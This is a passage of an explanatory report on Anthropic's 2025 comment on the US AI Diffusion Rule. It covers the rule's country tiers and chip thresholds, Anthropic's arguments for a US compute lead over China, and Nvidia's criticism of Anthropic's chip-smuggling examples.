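# Anthropic's 2025 submission on the AI Diffusion Rule and the US lead in computing power

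## What would the Diffusion Rule have done, and what changes did Anthropic ask for?

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or the Diffusion Rule, was a US export regulation that would have required a government license to ship advanced AI chips to any country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, published it on January 15, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, and gave exporters until May 15 to comply. On April 29 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, sent the department a comment supporting the rule and asking for changes, most of which would have made it stricter. The Trump administration abandoned the rule two days before the compliance deadline.

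Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) is a letter answering the department's call for public comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) received 67 comments. A day after sending its letter, Anthropic posted a short summary, *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025). "Compute" is the industry's word for the computing power that trains and runs AI models, and "compute advantage" is Anthropic's term for the US lead over China in the quantity and quality of that power. Anthropic had a stake in the outcome because it competes for scarce chips, and it praised the rule partly because it expected the rule to keep new data centers in the United States and under American control.

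### Why chips need a license

An export license is official permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer abroad. Most goods don't need one. For items on the control list, the exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Under a "presumption of approval", officials grant the license unless they find a reason not to, and under a "presumption of denial", they refuse it unless they find a reason to grant it. BIS's *License Exceptions* defines a license exception as a standing authorization to ship, under stated conditions, an item that would otherwise need a license.

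These powers extend beyond exports from the United States to "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and to foreign-made chips whose design or manufacture depends on American technology. They therefore cover most advanced chips made anywhere, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025).

AI chips are on the list because thousands of them can be used together to train the largest AI models. Training a model means adjusting the numbers inside it until its outputs become useful, which takes months for the largest models. According to the preamble to the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the bureau restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China in October 2022 because military and intelligence services would use AI for battlefield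 decisions, logistics, electronic warfare and mass surveillance. BIS extended the chip controls to more countries in October 2023 and added high-bandwidth memory, a key component of AI chips, in December 2024.

Those earlier rules covered even small quantities of chips going to adversaries, while the Diffusion Rule covered large quantities going to everyone else. BIS pointed to reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no license was required. It also wanted clusters capable of training the most advanced models, whoever owned them, to be located only in places it considered low-risk.

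### Three groups of countries

The license requirement applied worldwide, but BIS made exceptions. How much a buyer could get depended on both where the chips were going and where the buyer had its headquarters, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counted as Chinese.

Commentators call the three groups of countries tiers. Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 allies. Six were outside Europe: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. The 12 in Europe were Britain, Ireland, France, Germany, Spain, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Finland. Companies from these countries could buy chips for use within the group without a license or a limit if they signed a certificate about resale and use. Tier 3 was Macau plus the 23 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS kept the existing near-total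 ban on exports to them.

All other countries fell into Tier 2, a varied group that included Yemen, Switzerland, India, Israel, Singapore, the Gulf states and several NATO members, such as Poland. Almost all of the rule's new provisions applied to this tier.

BIS set its limits in total processing performance, or TPP. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) quotes the formula as 2 × MacTOPS × the bit length of the operation, added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately, and multiplying by bit length gives chips a higher score for working with longer, more precise numbers. A chip fell under the worldwide requirement if it scored 4,800 or more, or 1,600 or more with a high score for its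 size. An older exception still covered chips neither designed nor marketed for data centers, which exempted most gaming hardware.

Because TPP is an unfamiliar unit, the debate has measured computing power in H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia data center chip that came out in 2022, as the Institute for Progress notes. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, equates the country cap of 790 million TPP with 49,901 H100s, or about 15,830 TPP per chip. Dividing the other limits by the same figure converts them to H100s.

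| Limit for Tier 2 | TPP | H100s, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| No-license threshold, per owner per calendar year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Country cap with government assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Validated company, per country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Validated company, per country, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
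| Validated company, per country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

The country cap covered the whole three years, so a country that used up its allocation in 2025 would have had to wait until 2028. BIS would presume approval for applications up to the cap and refuse those beyond it. Each application had to include a purchase order, so that nobody could reserve part of a country's allocation without a real sale. The cap was measured in performance, so it allowed fewer chips with each new generation. CSIS calculates that 50,000 H100s have the same TPP as about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 13,200 of its GB300s.

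### The routes around the caps

Companies that passed vetting could get far more chips. A firm from a Tier 2 country could apply to become a National Validated End User, which meant meeting American requirements on physical security, cybersecurity, staff and suppliers, and disclosing its business ties with the governments and militaries of Tier 3 countries. If approved, it received the allowance in the last three rows of the table, separately for each country in which it operated. BIS chose those figures to keep such a company about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size that BIS expected the most advanced models to need. The chips did not count against the country cap, and several companies could hold the status in one country. The 50,000 figure that dominated press coverage therefore limited only buyers who had not gone through vetting, not the total number of chips a country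 could host.

Companies from Tier 1 could apply to be Universal Validated End Users, which let them build data centers anywhere outside Tier 3 with a single approval. They could place no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside Tier 1 and no more than 7% in any single Tier 2 country, and companies headquartered in the United States had to keep at least half of it there. An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put up to 250,000 in Tier 2, including up to 70,000 in Malaysia, and would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. Gibson Dunn found no precedent for such a requirement in the export regulations. It is an industrial policy as much as a security measure. CSIS observes that it would have changed little at first, since more than half of the world's AI data center capacity was already in the United States and more than three-quarters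 was in Tier 1.

BIS also tried to restrict remote access, in which a company rents chips in another country's data center instead of importing them. A Tier 1 buyer had to certify that it would not, without permission, rent its chips to customers from outside Tier 1 for training a very large model. Gibson Dunn describes the rule as closing the rental loophole for Chinese companies, but the certification covers only training runs above a set size.

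That size was 10^26 computational operations, which BIS also used as the threshold for its other new measure, a control on model weights. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run it. BIS required a license to send abroad the weights of any closed model (one whose developer has not published them) trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a presumption of denial for recipients from outside Tier 1. BIS argued that because weights are easy to copy, a single theft could put a model permanently in the wrong hands. It exempted published weights, and also closed models weaker than the best published one, because there would be little reason to steal them. Companies from Tier 1 could still store their weights in a Tier 2 data center that met security standards. The rule placed no new restrictions on ordinary use of a model over the internet.

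### The 1,700-chip threshold

Small buyers in Tier 2 could avoid all of this through a license exception called Low Processing Performance. It allowed 26.9 million TPP, which at 15,830 per chip comes to 1,699 H100s. CSIS puts the price of 50,000 H100s at about $1.25 billion, or $25,000 each, so the allowance was worth about $42 million, close to Anthropic's figure of about $40 million.

Its account of how the allowance worked is less accurate. In its summary, Anthropic called the threshold a potential loophole because "people can make multiple purchases just under this limit to avoid scrutiny." The longer submission also treats it as a limit on the size of an order. This misreading may have come from the White House's fact sheet, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which describes the allowance in terms of "chip orders" up to roughly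 1,700 advanced processors. But under the legal text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025), the limit applied to everything one owner, meaning the ultimate parent company, received in a calendar year from all sellers and through all intermediaries. A firm that bought 1,650 H100s in March and another 1,650 in June would have broken the rule with the June purchase, even if it had split the order between two subsidiaries.

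The wording left room for evasion by buyers who appeared to be unrelated. Ten companies with no visible common parent could have taken delivery of about 17,000 H100s in a year without anyone applying for a license. If one person secretly controlled all ten, the purchases would have been illegal. Reselling the chips to China would also have been illegal. The exception also barred buyers with a Chinese parent, and it did not authorize a buyer to pass chips to someone else in the same country. But the checks were weak. The buyer signed a certificate naming its ultimate owner and declaring that it had not already received its full 26.9 million TPP for the year, but it did not have to prove who owned it. The exporter had up to 30 days after shipping to send BIS a copy. For shipments of 3.2 million TPP or more (about 200 H100s), the exporter had to notify BIS beforehand but did not have to wait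 for an answer. A buyer could also lawfully purchase the full amount again each year, because the count restarted every January.

Anthropic was right that the threshold posed a smuggling risk but wrong about how the smuggling would work. Lowering the threshold would make smugglers set up more shell companies, but it wouldn't help expose them. At 500 chips per owner, the same 17,000 H100s would take 34 companies instead of ten. That would make smuggling harder, but it would also mean extra paperwork for every hospital and university that wants a few hundred chips. Buyers in most of Tier 2 had needed no license before, so even the 1,700-chip threshold would have tightened the law. The exceptions were places like the Gulf states and Central Asia, where every purchase had needed a license. CSIS points out that the threshold would have made small purchases easier there.

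### The requests

Anthropic wanted the government to keep the rule and change it only to strengthen it. The company worked out some of its specific requests in much more detail than others.

The most detailed request concerns Tier 2, and part of it would have loosened the rule. Anthropic wanted countries with secure data centers and sound controls on technology to be able to obtain more chips or move up to Tier 1, which had no cap, possibly by signing agreements with Washington on preventing smuggling. This built on BIS's existing offer to double a country's cap in return for government assurances. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* estimates the doubled cap at roughly 100,000 high-end chips.

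In the same paragraph, Anthropic asked for a new restriction under which a country at high risk of smuggling would have to sign an agreement before hosting data centers with more than 50,000 chips from US companies. The agreement would require the country to align its export controls with those of the United States, take security measures against smuggling and remote access by China, and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military. BIS had imposed no such condition on host governments. Under its rule, a validated American cloud company could place up to 7% of its computing power in a Tier 2 country, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) estimates that 7% could amount to hundreds of thousands of chips. For validated companies from Tier 2 countries, according to CSIS, government assurances were "strongly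 encouraged" but not required. Anthropic's condition would have given the US government a say over the largest foreign projects, including those of American firms.

Anthropic left the restrictive half of this request out of its public summary, so someone who read only the summary would take the whole proposal for a concession to Tier 2. In the submission, Anthropic did not name the high-risk countries, and it set its limit by number of chips, whereas BIS used performance. By CSIS's conversion, 50,000 GB300s deliver almost four times the computing power of 50,000 H100s, so a limit on the number of chips would have allowed more computing power each year.

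Anthropic asked for a lower no-license threshold but proposed no number. It wrote that choosing one would take a thorough analysis weighing smuggling risk against commercial convenience, and it suggested leaving the decision to the four members of the End-User Review Committee, a panel of officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy. For enforcement, it asked for more money for BIS and more capacity for analysis and monitoring, again without a figure. The threshold depended heavily on signed certificates, and only investigators can find out who owns a shell company, so this may have been the request most relevant to shell companies.

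Anthropic asked the government, in half a sentence, to "implement appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights." BIS had already written such a restriction into the rule. Anthropic did not say whether it wanted that control kept, widened or redrawn, and the list of recommendations that follows doesn't mention it. Because Anthropic develops closed models, the control would have applied to the company itself, though the exception for Tier 1 companies would have softened the effect.

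### The case against a pause

Finally, Anthropic asked the administration to keep the rule in force and the May 15 deadline unchanged while making any revisions. It argued that Chinese firms were already stockpiling and that any delay would give them more time to do so. The company tied this request to its forecast that extremely capable AI could be 18 to 36 months away.

Its main evidence concerned the H20, a less powerful Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could buy freely until the Trump administration imposed a license requirement in April 2025. Anthropic cited press reports that Nvidia had shipped about a million H20s to China in 2024, worth $12 billion, and that Chinese firms had then ordered another 1.3 million, worth $16 billion, before the restriction. Anthropic also cited China's imports of chipmaking equipment, which rose 46% in 2023 to $27.4 billion. Imports from the Netherlands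 nearly doubled, from $1.7 billion to $3.2 billion, over the first eight months of that year, as controls on such machines were tightening.

The equipment figures fit the pattern Anthropic described, in which buyers who expect a restriction purchase early. The H20 figures are harder to interpret because they combine deliveries with orders, and an order adds nothing to a stockpile if a new license requirement blocks it. Buyers also had reasons to order H20s besides fear of a ban. The headline of the Reuters report that Anthropic cited for the 2024 shipments attributes a jump in H20 orders to Chinese firms' adoption of DeepSeek's models.

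More important, these purchases were unrelated to the May 15 deadline. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) notes that the H20 fell below the performance threshold and did not count against the rule's caps. BIS had also left the restrictions on China itself unchanged, so the Diffusion Rule would have made no difference to a Chinese firm ordering H20s in March 2025. A rush of H100s and newer chips into Malaysia or the Gulf between January and May 2025, followed by their diversion to China, would have supported Anthropic's point. Anthropic wrote that Chinese firms were stockpiling "ahead of" the deadline, but gave no figures for that.

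Its reasoning can still hold without them. Until May 15, most Tier 2 countries could import any number of advanced chips without a license, and a pause would have prolonged that. BIS had tried to reduce the incentive to import chips early by announcing that exports would count against the country caps from January. But it planned to count the chips it had licensed, so it would have counted few of those going to countries that didn't yet need licenses.

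## Why did Anthropic say the US needed a lead in compute, and does its evidence hold up?

Anthropic supported the rule by arguing that powerful AI could arrive in late 2026 or 2027, and that the first country to build it would gain a "decisive strategic advantage." It said that building powerful AI takes enormous amounts of compute and that China is short of compute, so controls on chips would matter most right away. The claims about compute have held up fairly well since April 2025, although several of the numbers behind them are weaker evidence than they appear. Anthropic gave no argument for the claim about decisive advantage.

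### The forecast

Anthropic used "powerful AI" to mean systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can use every interface available to a person working at a computer. These systems would also reason on their own through tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections. Anthropic called this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter." It had given the White House much the same forecast in March, according to *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* (Jones, 2025).

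By early December 2026, AI had met part of the definition. In mathematics it had arguably passed the standard. Live Science reported in September that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Results on long tasks are more mixed. The evaluator METR reported in November that public models succeed half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. That is several working days, but not weeks, and a 50% success rate is low for an employee. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that the company's agents finished 46% of research tasks without help when the tasks would take a person two to four hours. The forecast still has all of 2027 to come true, and so far it looks reasonable.

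### A decisive advantage?

Anthropic discussed the decisive strategic advantage in only one sentence. It did not say whether the advantage would be military or economic, or why a rival could not cancel it by building the same technology a year later.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, came closest to supplying the missing argument. CNAS (2025) wrote three months later that a country with more compute can train the best systems, deploy them at scale and run the experiments that lead to further breakthroughs. It expected these advantages to reinforce each other, making it ever harder for other countries to catch up.

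The most serious objection is that replicating a leader's models costs much less than developing them first. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went into the final training runs of released models. Most of the rest paid for finding out what works, and a competitor who can learn that from the leader could replicate the result for a fraction of the cost.

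If so, being first brings a head start, but not necessarily a decisive one. If the leader's AI greatly sped up AI research, a lead of seven months might become impossible to close. Otherwise, it would be a commercial advantage and perhaps a temporary military one. Anthropic needed to argue that AI would speed up research this much, but it did not make that argument.

### Does capability depend on compute?

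Anthropic based this part of its argument on scaling laws, the finding that a model's performance improves predictably as its size, training data and training compute increase. It noted that the compute used for notable AI systems had doubled roughly every six months since 2010.

Scaling laws describe how performance improves with more compute when methods stay the same, but methods also improve. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre 2024), a CNAS study that Anthropic cited for another purpose, assumes that algorithmic progress halves the compute needed for a given result every 8.4 months. So compute determines who can reach the frontier first, but a lead in compute stops rivals from matching any particular level of capability for only a few years.

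Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows how much design can reduce the compute a large model needs. It has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but uses only 104 billion of them at each step. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that its main training run took about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, assuming its training corpus was as large as that of a comparable Chinese model. That is about a quarter of the Diffusion Rule's 10^26 threshold, so a Chinese company could have rented chips in an allied country for such a run without triggering the rule's limit on remote training.

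### Fivefold against threefold

Anthropic's main evidence that China was short of compute was a difference in growth rates. It wrote that since late 2021, American labs had increased their training compute fivefold a year and Chinese labs only threefold. At those rates, the ratio of American to Chinese training compute grows by a factor of 5/3 each year, or about 2.8 over two years and 4.6 over three.

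Anthropic took the figures from Epoch AI, which compared models developed in China with models from everywhere else, not just the United States. Epoch's preferred estimates were 4.8 and 2.9. It also published estimates from other reasonable fits to the same data, and the compounded result is sensitive to which fit is used.

| Estimate | Yearly growth outside China | Yearly growth in China | Ratio multiplies in two years by | In three years by |
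|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's rounded figures | 5 | 3 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Epoch's preferred fit, ten largest models | 4.8 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Largest model only | 4.2 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Fit chosen on one statistical criterion alone | 4.3 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

The gap widens in every row, as Anthropic's argument requires. But Anthropic also wrote that export controls had "seemingly slowed" Chinese labs. Epoch's preferred fit puts the Chinese slowdown at October 2021, and the fit in the last row puts it at April 2021, both before the chip controls of October 2022. The controls therefore can't have started the slowdown, though they may have kept Chinese growth from recovering. Fast growth before 2021 may have been labs catching up from a low base.

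### Huawei's chips

Anthropic compared chips by how many trillion operations a second they perform for each watt of electricity. Nvidia's figure rose 167%, from 0.78 for the A100 in 2020 to 2.08 for the GB200. Over roughly the same period, Huawei's rose 14%, from 0.91 for its first Ascend 910 in 2019 to 1.04 for the Ascend 910C.

The arithmetic is right, but efficiency per watt is an odd way to measure the US lead in computing power. It matters most where electricity is scarce, and China leads in power generation and grid construction, as the legal-affairs site Lawfare points out. Performance per chip, which Anthropic also gives, is a more useful comparison. One Nvidia GB200 processor does 2,500 trillion operations a second and one Huawei 910C does 780, so Huawei needs more than three chips to match one of Nvidia's.

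Epoch AI cites a teardown which found that the 910C's processors came from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and its memory from South Korea. The chip therefore didn't show what Chinese factories could do, and China's own industry was weaker than Anthropic's table implied.

On manufacturing, Anthropic wrote, citing CSIS, that only 20% of Huawei's 910B chips came out free of defects, and that this yield had not changed between 2020 and 2025. A low yield raises costs and cuts output, but a designer can work around it by using smaller pieces of silicon, which are less likely to contain a defect. For its next chip, the Ascend 950, Huawei shrank the two pieces from about 665 square millimeters each to about 400, which Epoch thinks it did to improve yield. If defects fall evenly across the silicon, a process that yields 20% at the old size would yield about 38% at the new one.

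By 2026 the bottleneck had moved to high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies can't yet make in quantity. Epoch estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output of computing power could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

### What DeepSeek's founder said

Anthropic's main evidence comes from Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The submission quotes him as naming "the embargo on high-end chips" as the company's main constraint, and as saying that Chinese companies need twice the computing power to get the same results, or up to four times as much when "data efficiency gaps" are included.

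A shortage of chips and inefficient training are separate problems, but Anthropic merged them in its public summary. It wrote that chip restrictions require Chinese companies "to use 2-4x more power," which sounds like electricity and presents the restrictions as the cause. A lab whose models learn less from each piece of data would need extra computation even with Nvidia's best chips. Liang's multiplier describes how efficiently Chinese labs train their models, not how many chips they lack, though inefficient training does make a shortage more harmful.

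Liang Wenfeng's later remarks support Anthropic more directly. In July 2026 he told investors that China trailed the United States by 6 to 18 months, mainly because it lacked computing power, not talent (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*). He was raising money at the time, which gave him a reason to describe the problem as one that money could fix. At the same meeting, he said Chinese chips had a historic opening to replace foreign ones, according to TechNews' *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026).

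DeepSeek's record is also evidence both for and against Anthropic's argument. Anthropic pointed out that the company had bought 10,000 A100s before the controls applied to them, which shows that it valued American chips. But DeepSeek then produced a model close to the American frontier with far less hardware than its rivals had. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) attributes this to better memory management and synthetic data, and concludes that Chinese labs are adapting to their hardware limits more than suffering from them.

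### Tenfold training costs by 2027

Anthropic warned that by 2027 countries using older chips could face training costs ten times higher than those using current ones. In its summary, Anthropic bases this figure on computing power "doubling every two years." At that rate, the gap would reach only a factor of two between the rule's start in 2025 and 2027, and would take about 6.6 years to reach a factor of ten.

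The missing years are in Anthropic's source, where Scharre asked what would happen to a country that could get no chip better than the A100 of 2020 while everyone else's performance per dollar doubled every 2.1 years. Over seven years, performance per dollar would double 3.3 times, a tenfold increase. The starting date is defensible because the export threshold of 4,800 TPP is just below the A100's score of 4,992. But the penalty would come from the older controls on China, which the Diffusion Rule did not change.

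Scharre called the projection an upper bound, since it assumes that controls work perfectly and that Chinese chips never improve. The second assumption conflicts with Anthropic's own table, which lists the 910C as two and a half times as fast as an A100. More recent figures suggest a smaller penalty. Epoch compares Nvidia's B300, at roughly $40,000, with Huawei's Ascend 950DT, at an assumed $20,000, and finds that Nvidia offers 3.4 times as much computation per dollar. Cunningham puts Nvidia's advantage in actual training at eight to ten times per chip. If Huawei's chips sell for half as much as Nvidia's, training on them would be four or five times as expensive, which is a large penalty but about half of what Anthropic warned of.

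Anthropic also left out Scharre's other main finding. He expected that even under perfect controls, restricted countries would train models matching the leading ones after a delay of only two to three years, because algorithmic progress would keep making such models cheaper to train.

### Would data centers have gone the way of solar panels?

Anthropic also argued that without controls, subsidies and cheap energy would draw AI data centers abroad, and within three to five years the United States could depend on foreign data centers for its own computing. It compared this to what had happened with solar panels, batteries and chips. American inventors developed solar panels and lithium-ion batteries, but Chinese firms now control more than 90% of the solar industry and 80% of battery production capacity. The American share of world chip production fell from 40% in 1990 to 12%.

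The comparison is weak because those figures describe where factories are, while the Diffusion Rule regulated where finished chips go. The rule would not have brought chip factories back from Taiwan. Also, a country that learns to make solar panels can keep making them without American help, but a data center in the Gulf needs new American chips every few years. Washington would therefore keep its leverage as long as no one else sold comparable chips.

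Anthropic's argument about scarcity is better. It said there weren't enough chips and grid equipment to build in the United States and overseas at once, so a data center abroad would take the place of one at home. CNAS (2026) reports that company leaders still name chip manufacturing capacity as the main limit on construction. But a shortage doesn't necessarily mean the chips will go abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States, and the Diffusion Rule's caps were not in effect at any point in that period. Anthropic's three-to-five-year period ends in 2028 at the earliest, so offshoring could still happen, but there was little sign of it by October 2026.

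### The gap in 2026

The same estimate puts China's share of compute at about 10%, including the chips China makes itself, which gives the US a lead of roughly seven to one. Smuggled chips account for a good part of China's share. Huawei's Horinger data center in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, in Tennessee.

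The difference is larger still in new production. Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia ships 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of the range. Some defenders of the controls overstate the gap. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* says that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. On Epoch's numbers, a 13-fold increase would reach half of Nvidia's 2026 level, so the claim holds only if Nvidia's own output grows nearly eightfold in a year.

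The gap between models is much narrower than the gap in hardware. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka put the best Chinese model with published weights about three months behind the best public American ones on December 3, 2026. That comparison leaves out the stronger models that American labs have not released.

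At Epoch's growth rate of 4.8-fold a year, training compute outside China takes about 15 months to grow sevenfold. A sevenfold lead in compute should therefore put Chinese models about 15 months behind if both sides put the same share of their chips into their largest models. The actual gap has usually been half that or less, probably because following takes fewer resources than leading.

But compute also determines how many copies of a model a country can run. If powerful AI is, in Anthropic's metaphor, a country of geniuses in a data center, then the side with seven times the compute has seven times as many geniuses, even if both sides have the same model. Anthropic didn't make this argument, but it is a better one for a compute lead than the race to be first, and it doesn't depend on keeping a secret or winning by a few months.

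### Did the controls work or backfire?

Critics of export controls argue that scarcity pushed China into building its own chips and getting more out of them. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) says that Chinese chip production sped up as controls tightened, and that the shortage probably encouraged many of the techniques Chinese labs later published. Huawei's AI chip revenue is on course to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

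The most striking example comes from the delivery company Meituan, which announced in 2026 that it had trained LongCat 2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham judges this technically feasible and estimates that the final run would have taken about 33 days on older Huawei-class hardware. The model is competent but well short of the frontier. He calculates that a run on the scale of Kimi K3 would take about 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips and about five days on 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. On these figures, the controls make a large model slower and more expensive to build, but not impossible.

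It is harder to say how much of this effort the controls caused. Huawei launched its Ascend line in 2019, three years before the main chip controls. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, find that the later US decision to sell Nvidia's H200 to China has not visibly altered China's push for domestic chips. China apparently wants its own supply whether or not the US sells to it. There is a stronger case that the controls spurred work on efficiency, since a lab with plenty of chips has less reason to economize.

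The controls have limited how much compute China has, and domestic production has come nowhere near making up the difference, but the controls have not made Chinese models fall further behind. CNAS predicted in July 2025 that the capability gap "should widen," but for public models it hasn't.

Anthropic also said the time to act was "now—not later," because controls work best while Chinese chips are much worse than American ones. But Epoch expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030, so that gap was not about to close. The case for urgency rested almost entirely on the forecast that powerful AI was near.

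The evidence for a compute lead also doesn't settle whether this particular rule was justified. The Institute for Progress attributes China's inability to make AI chips at scale to controls on chipmaking equipment, which the Diffusion Rule didn't change. According to Jones, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the rule a "less immediate concern" in February 2025. Direct sales to China were already barred, so the rule could reduce China's compute mainly by keeping Chinese companies from getting chips, or access to them, through other countries.

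## What did Nvidia and other critics reply, and what does the record on smuggling show?

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips the rule covered, responded to Anthropic on May 1, 2025 by mocking two of its smuggling examples. Both examples were real seizures, but neither involved AI chips. Guilty pleas since then support Anthropic's broader claim that organized groups were smuggling controlled chips to China in quantity. The pleas support the Diffusion Rule itself less strongly, because the rule would have blocked only some of the smugglers' routes.

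### Nvidia's two statements

Nvidia had already attacked the rule in January 2025. Ned Finkle, its vice president of government affairs, called it a "200+ page regulatory morass, drafted in secret" that would weaken American companies abroad without improving US security. He said it would control technology already found in gaming PCs, and contrasted it with the first Trump administration's approach, saying America had won then by innovating, competing and sharing its technology.

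Some of this was wrong. The rule exempted most gaming hardware, and the drafting can't have been very secret, since Fortune (2025) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had lobbied against the rule without success.

In May, an Nvidia spokesperson criticized Anthropic, saying American firms should "focus on innovation and rise to the challenge" instead of telling "tall tales" about "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" being smuggled in baby bumps or with live lobsters. The spokesperson added that China has half of the world's AI researchers and capable experts "at every layer of the AI stack," and that America "cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI." Anthropic replied that national security is bigger than any single company's interest and that shell companies and smuggling are well documented (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'*).

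The point about talent does not help Nvidia, because if China already has the researchers, chips are a more likely bottleneck. Anthropic was arguing this, and DeepSeek's founder has said the same. Nvidia ridiculed two easily mocked examples that Anthropic had chosen, but it did not deny in this statement that smugglers were getting AI chips into China.

### The baby bump and the lobsters

Chinese customs officers stopped the woman with the false belly on November 25, 2022, as she crossed from Macau into Zhuhai. She was carrying 202 processors and nine smartphones, according to Bloomberg's *Woman With Fake Baby Bump Caught Smuggling Computer Chips Into China* (2022). The processors were Intel's Alder Lake models, which are made for ordinary PCs and are far too weak for the AI chip controls to cover. Anthropic could have seen this in its own footnote, which cites an article with the model name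 in its title. Bloomberg notes that smugglers usually bring iPhones into China because import taxes make them expensive there, and a similar motive could explain the processors.

The lobster case dates from April 2023, when Hong Kong Customs intercepted a supposedly empty car leaving the city by the bridge to Zhuhai and Macau and found live lobsters and graphics cards in the trunk. PC Gamer's *Two men are facing jail time after trying to smuggle GPUs* reports that the cards were 70 Nvidia Quadro K2200s, a 2014 model that sold for about $160.

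By the export rules' formula, these cards were far less powerful than an AI chip. A K2200 has 640 processing cores, according to Tom's Hardware's *Smugglers Hid 70 Graphics Cards Among 617 Pounds of Live Lobster*, and runs at roughly 1.1 gigahertz. If each core does one multiply-and-add per cycle, the card does about 0.7 trillion a second. Multiplying by 2 and by a bit length of 32 gives a TPP of about 45, against the rule's main limit of 4,800. All 70 cards together had about a fifth of the computing power of one H100.

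The stories were true, but Anthropic was wrong to offer them as cases of smugglers trying "to circumvent export controls." *How lobsters and prosthetic baby bumps entered the AI chip debate* (Combs, 2025) traced both to the footnotes within a week or so and pointed out that the hardware was far too weak to fall under those controls. Nvidia's description of AI hardware as large and heavy was selective too. It fits a full Blackwell system, which Combs compares to a car, but Nvidia also sells the H100 as a card about 27 centimeters long.

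### South Korea and Singapore

Anthropic's submission also described a South Korean company that sent 53,000 banned American chips, worth $12 million, to China between August 2020 and August 2023. The article Anthropic cited, Tom's Hardware's *Chip smuggling operation that sent 53,000 banned American chips to China*, describes them as analog-to-digital converters, restricted because they could be used in weapons of mass destruction. They were not AI accelerators, and were worth about $226 each, while an Nvidia H100 costs around $25,000.

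The Asia Business Daily's *Domestic Dealer Company Smuggling 'Semiconductor IC Chips' to China Caught by Customs* reports that the dealer was accused of colluding with a telecom equipment company to order more chips than that company needed, and of flying the surplus to China disguised as samples. The method is more relevant than the goods, because smugglers could use it for AI chips too. But South Korea was in Tier 1, where the Diffusion Rule set no caps, so the rule would have done little to prevent such smuggling there.

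Anthropic's best example was from Singapore, where it said prosecutors had alleged a $390 million scheme to transfer servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. That is about nine times what one owner could have received in a year under the rule's no-license threshold. The scheme was still only an allegation, and the Reuters headline in the footnote calls it a fraud case. Anthropic did not name this case in its public summary. It referred only to "hundreds of millions of dollars worth of chips" and gave details of the lobster case instead.

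### What prosecutors have proved since

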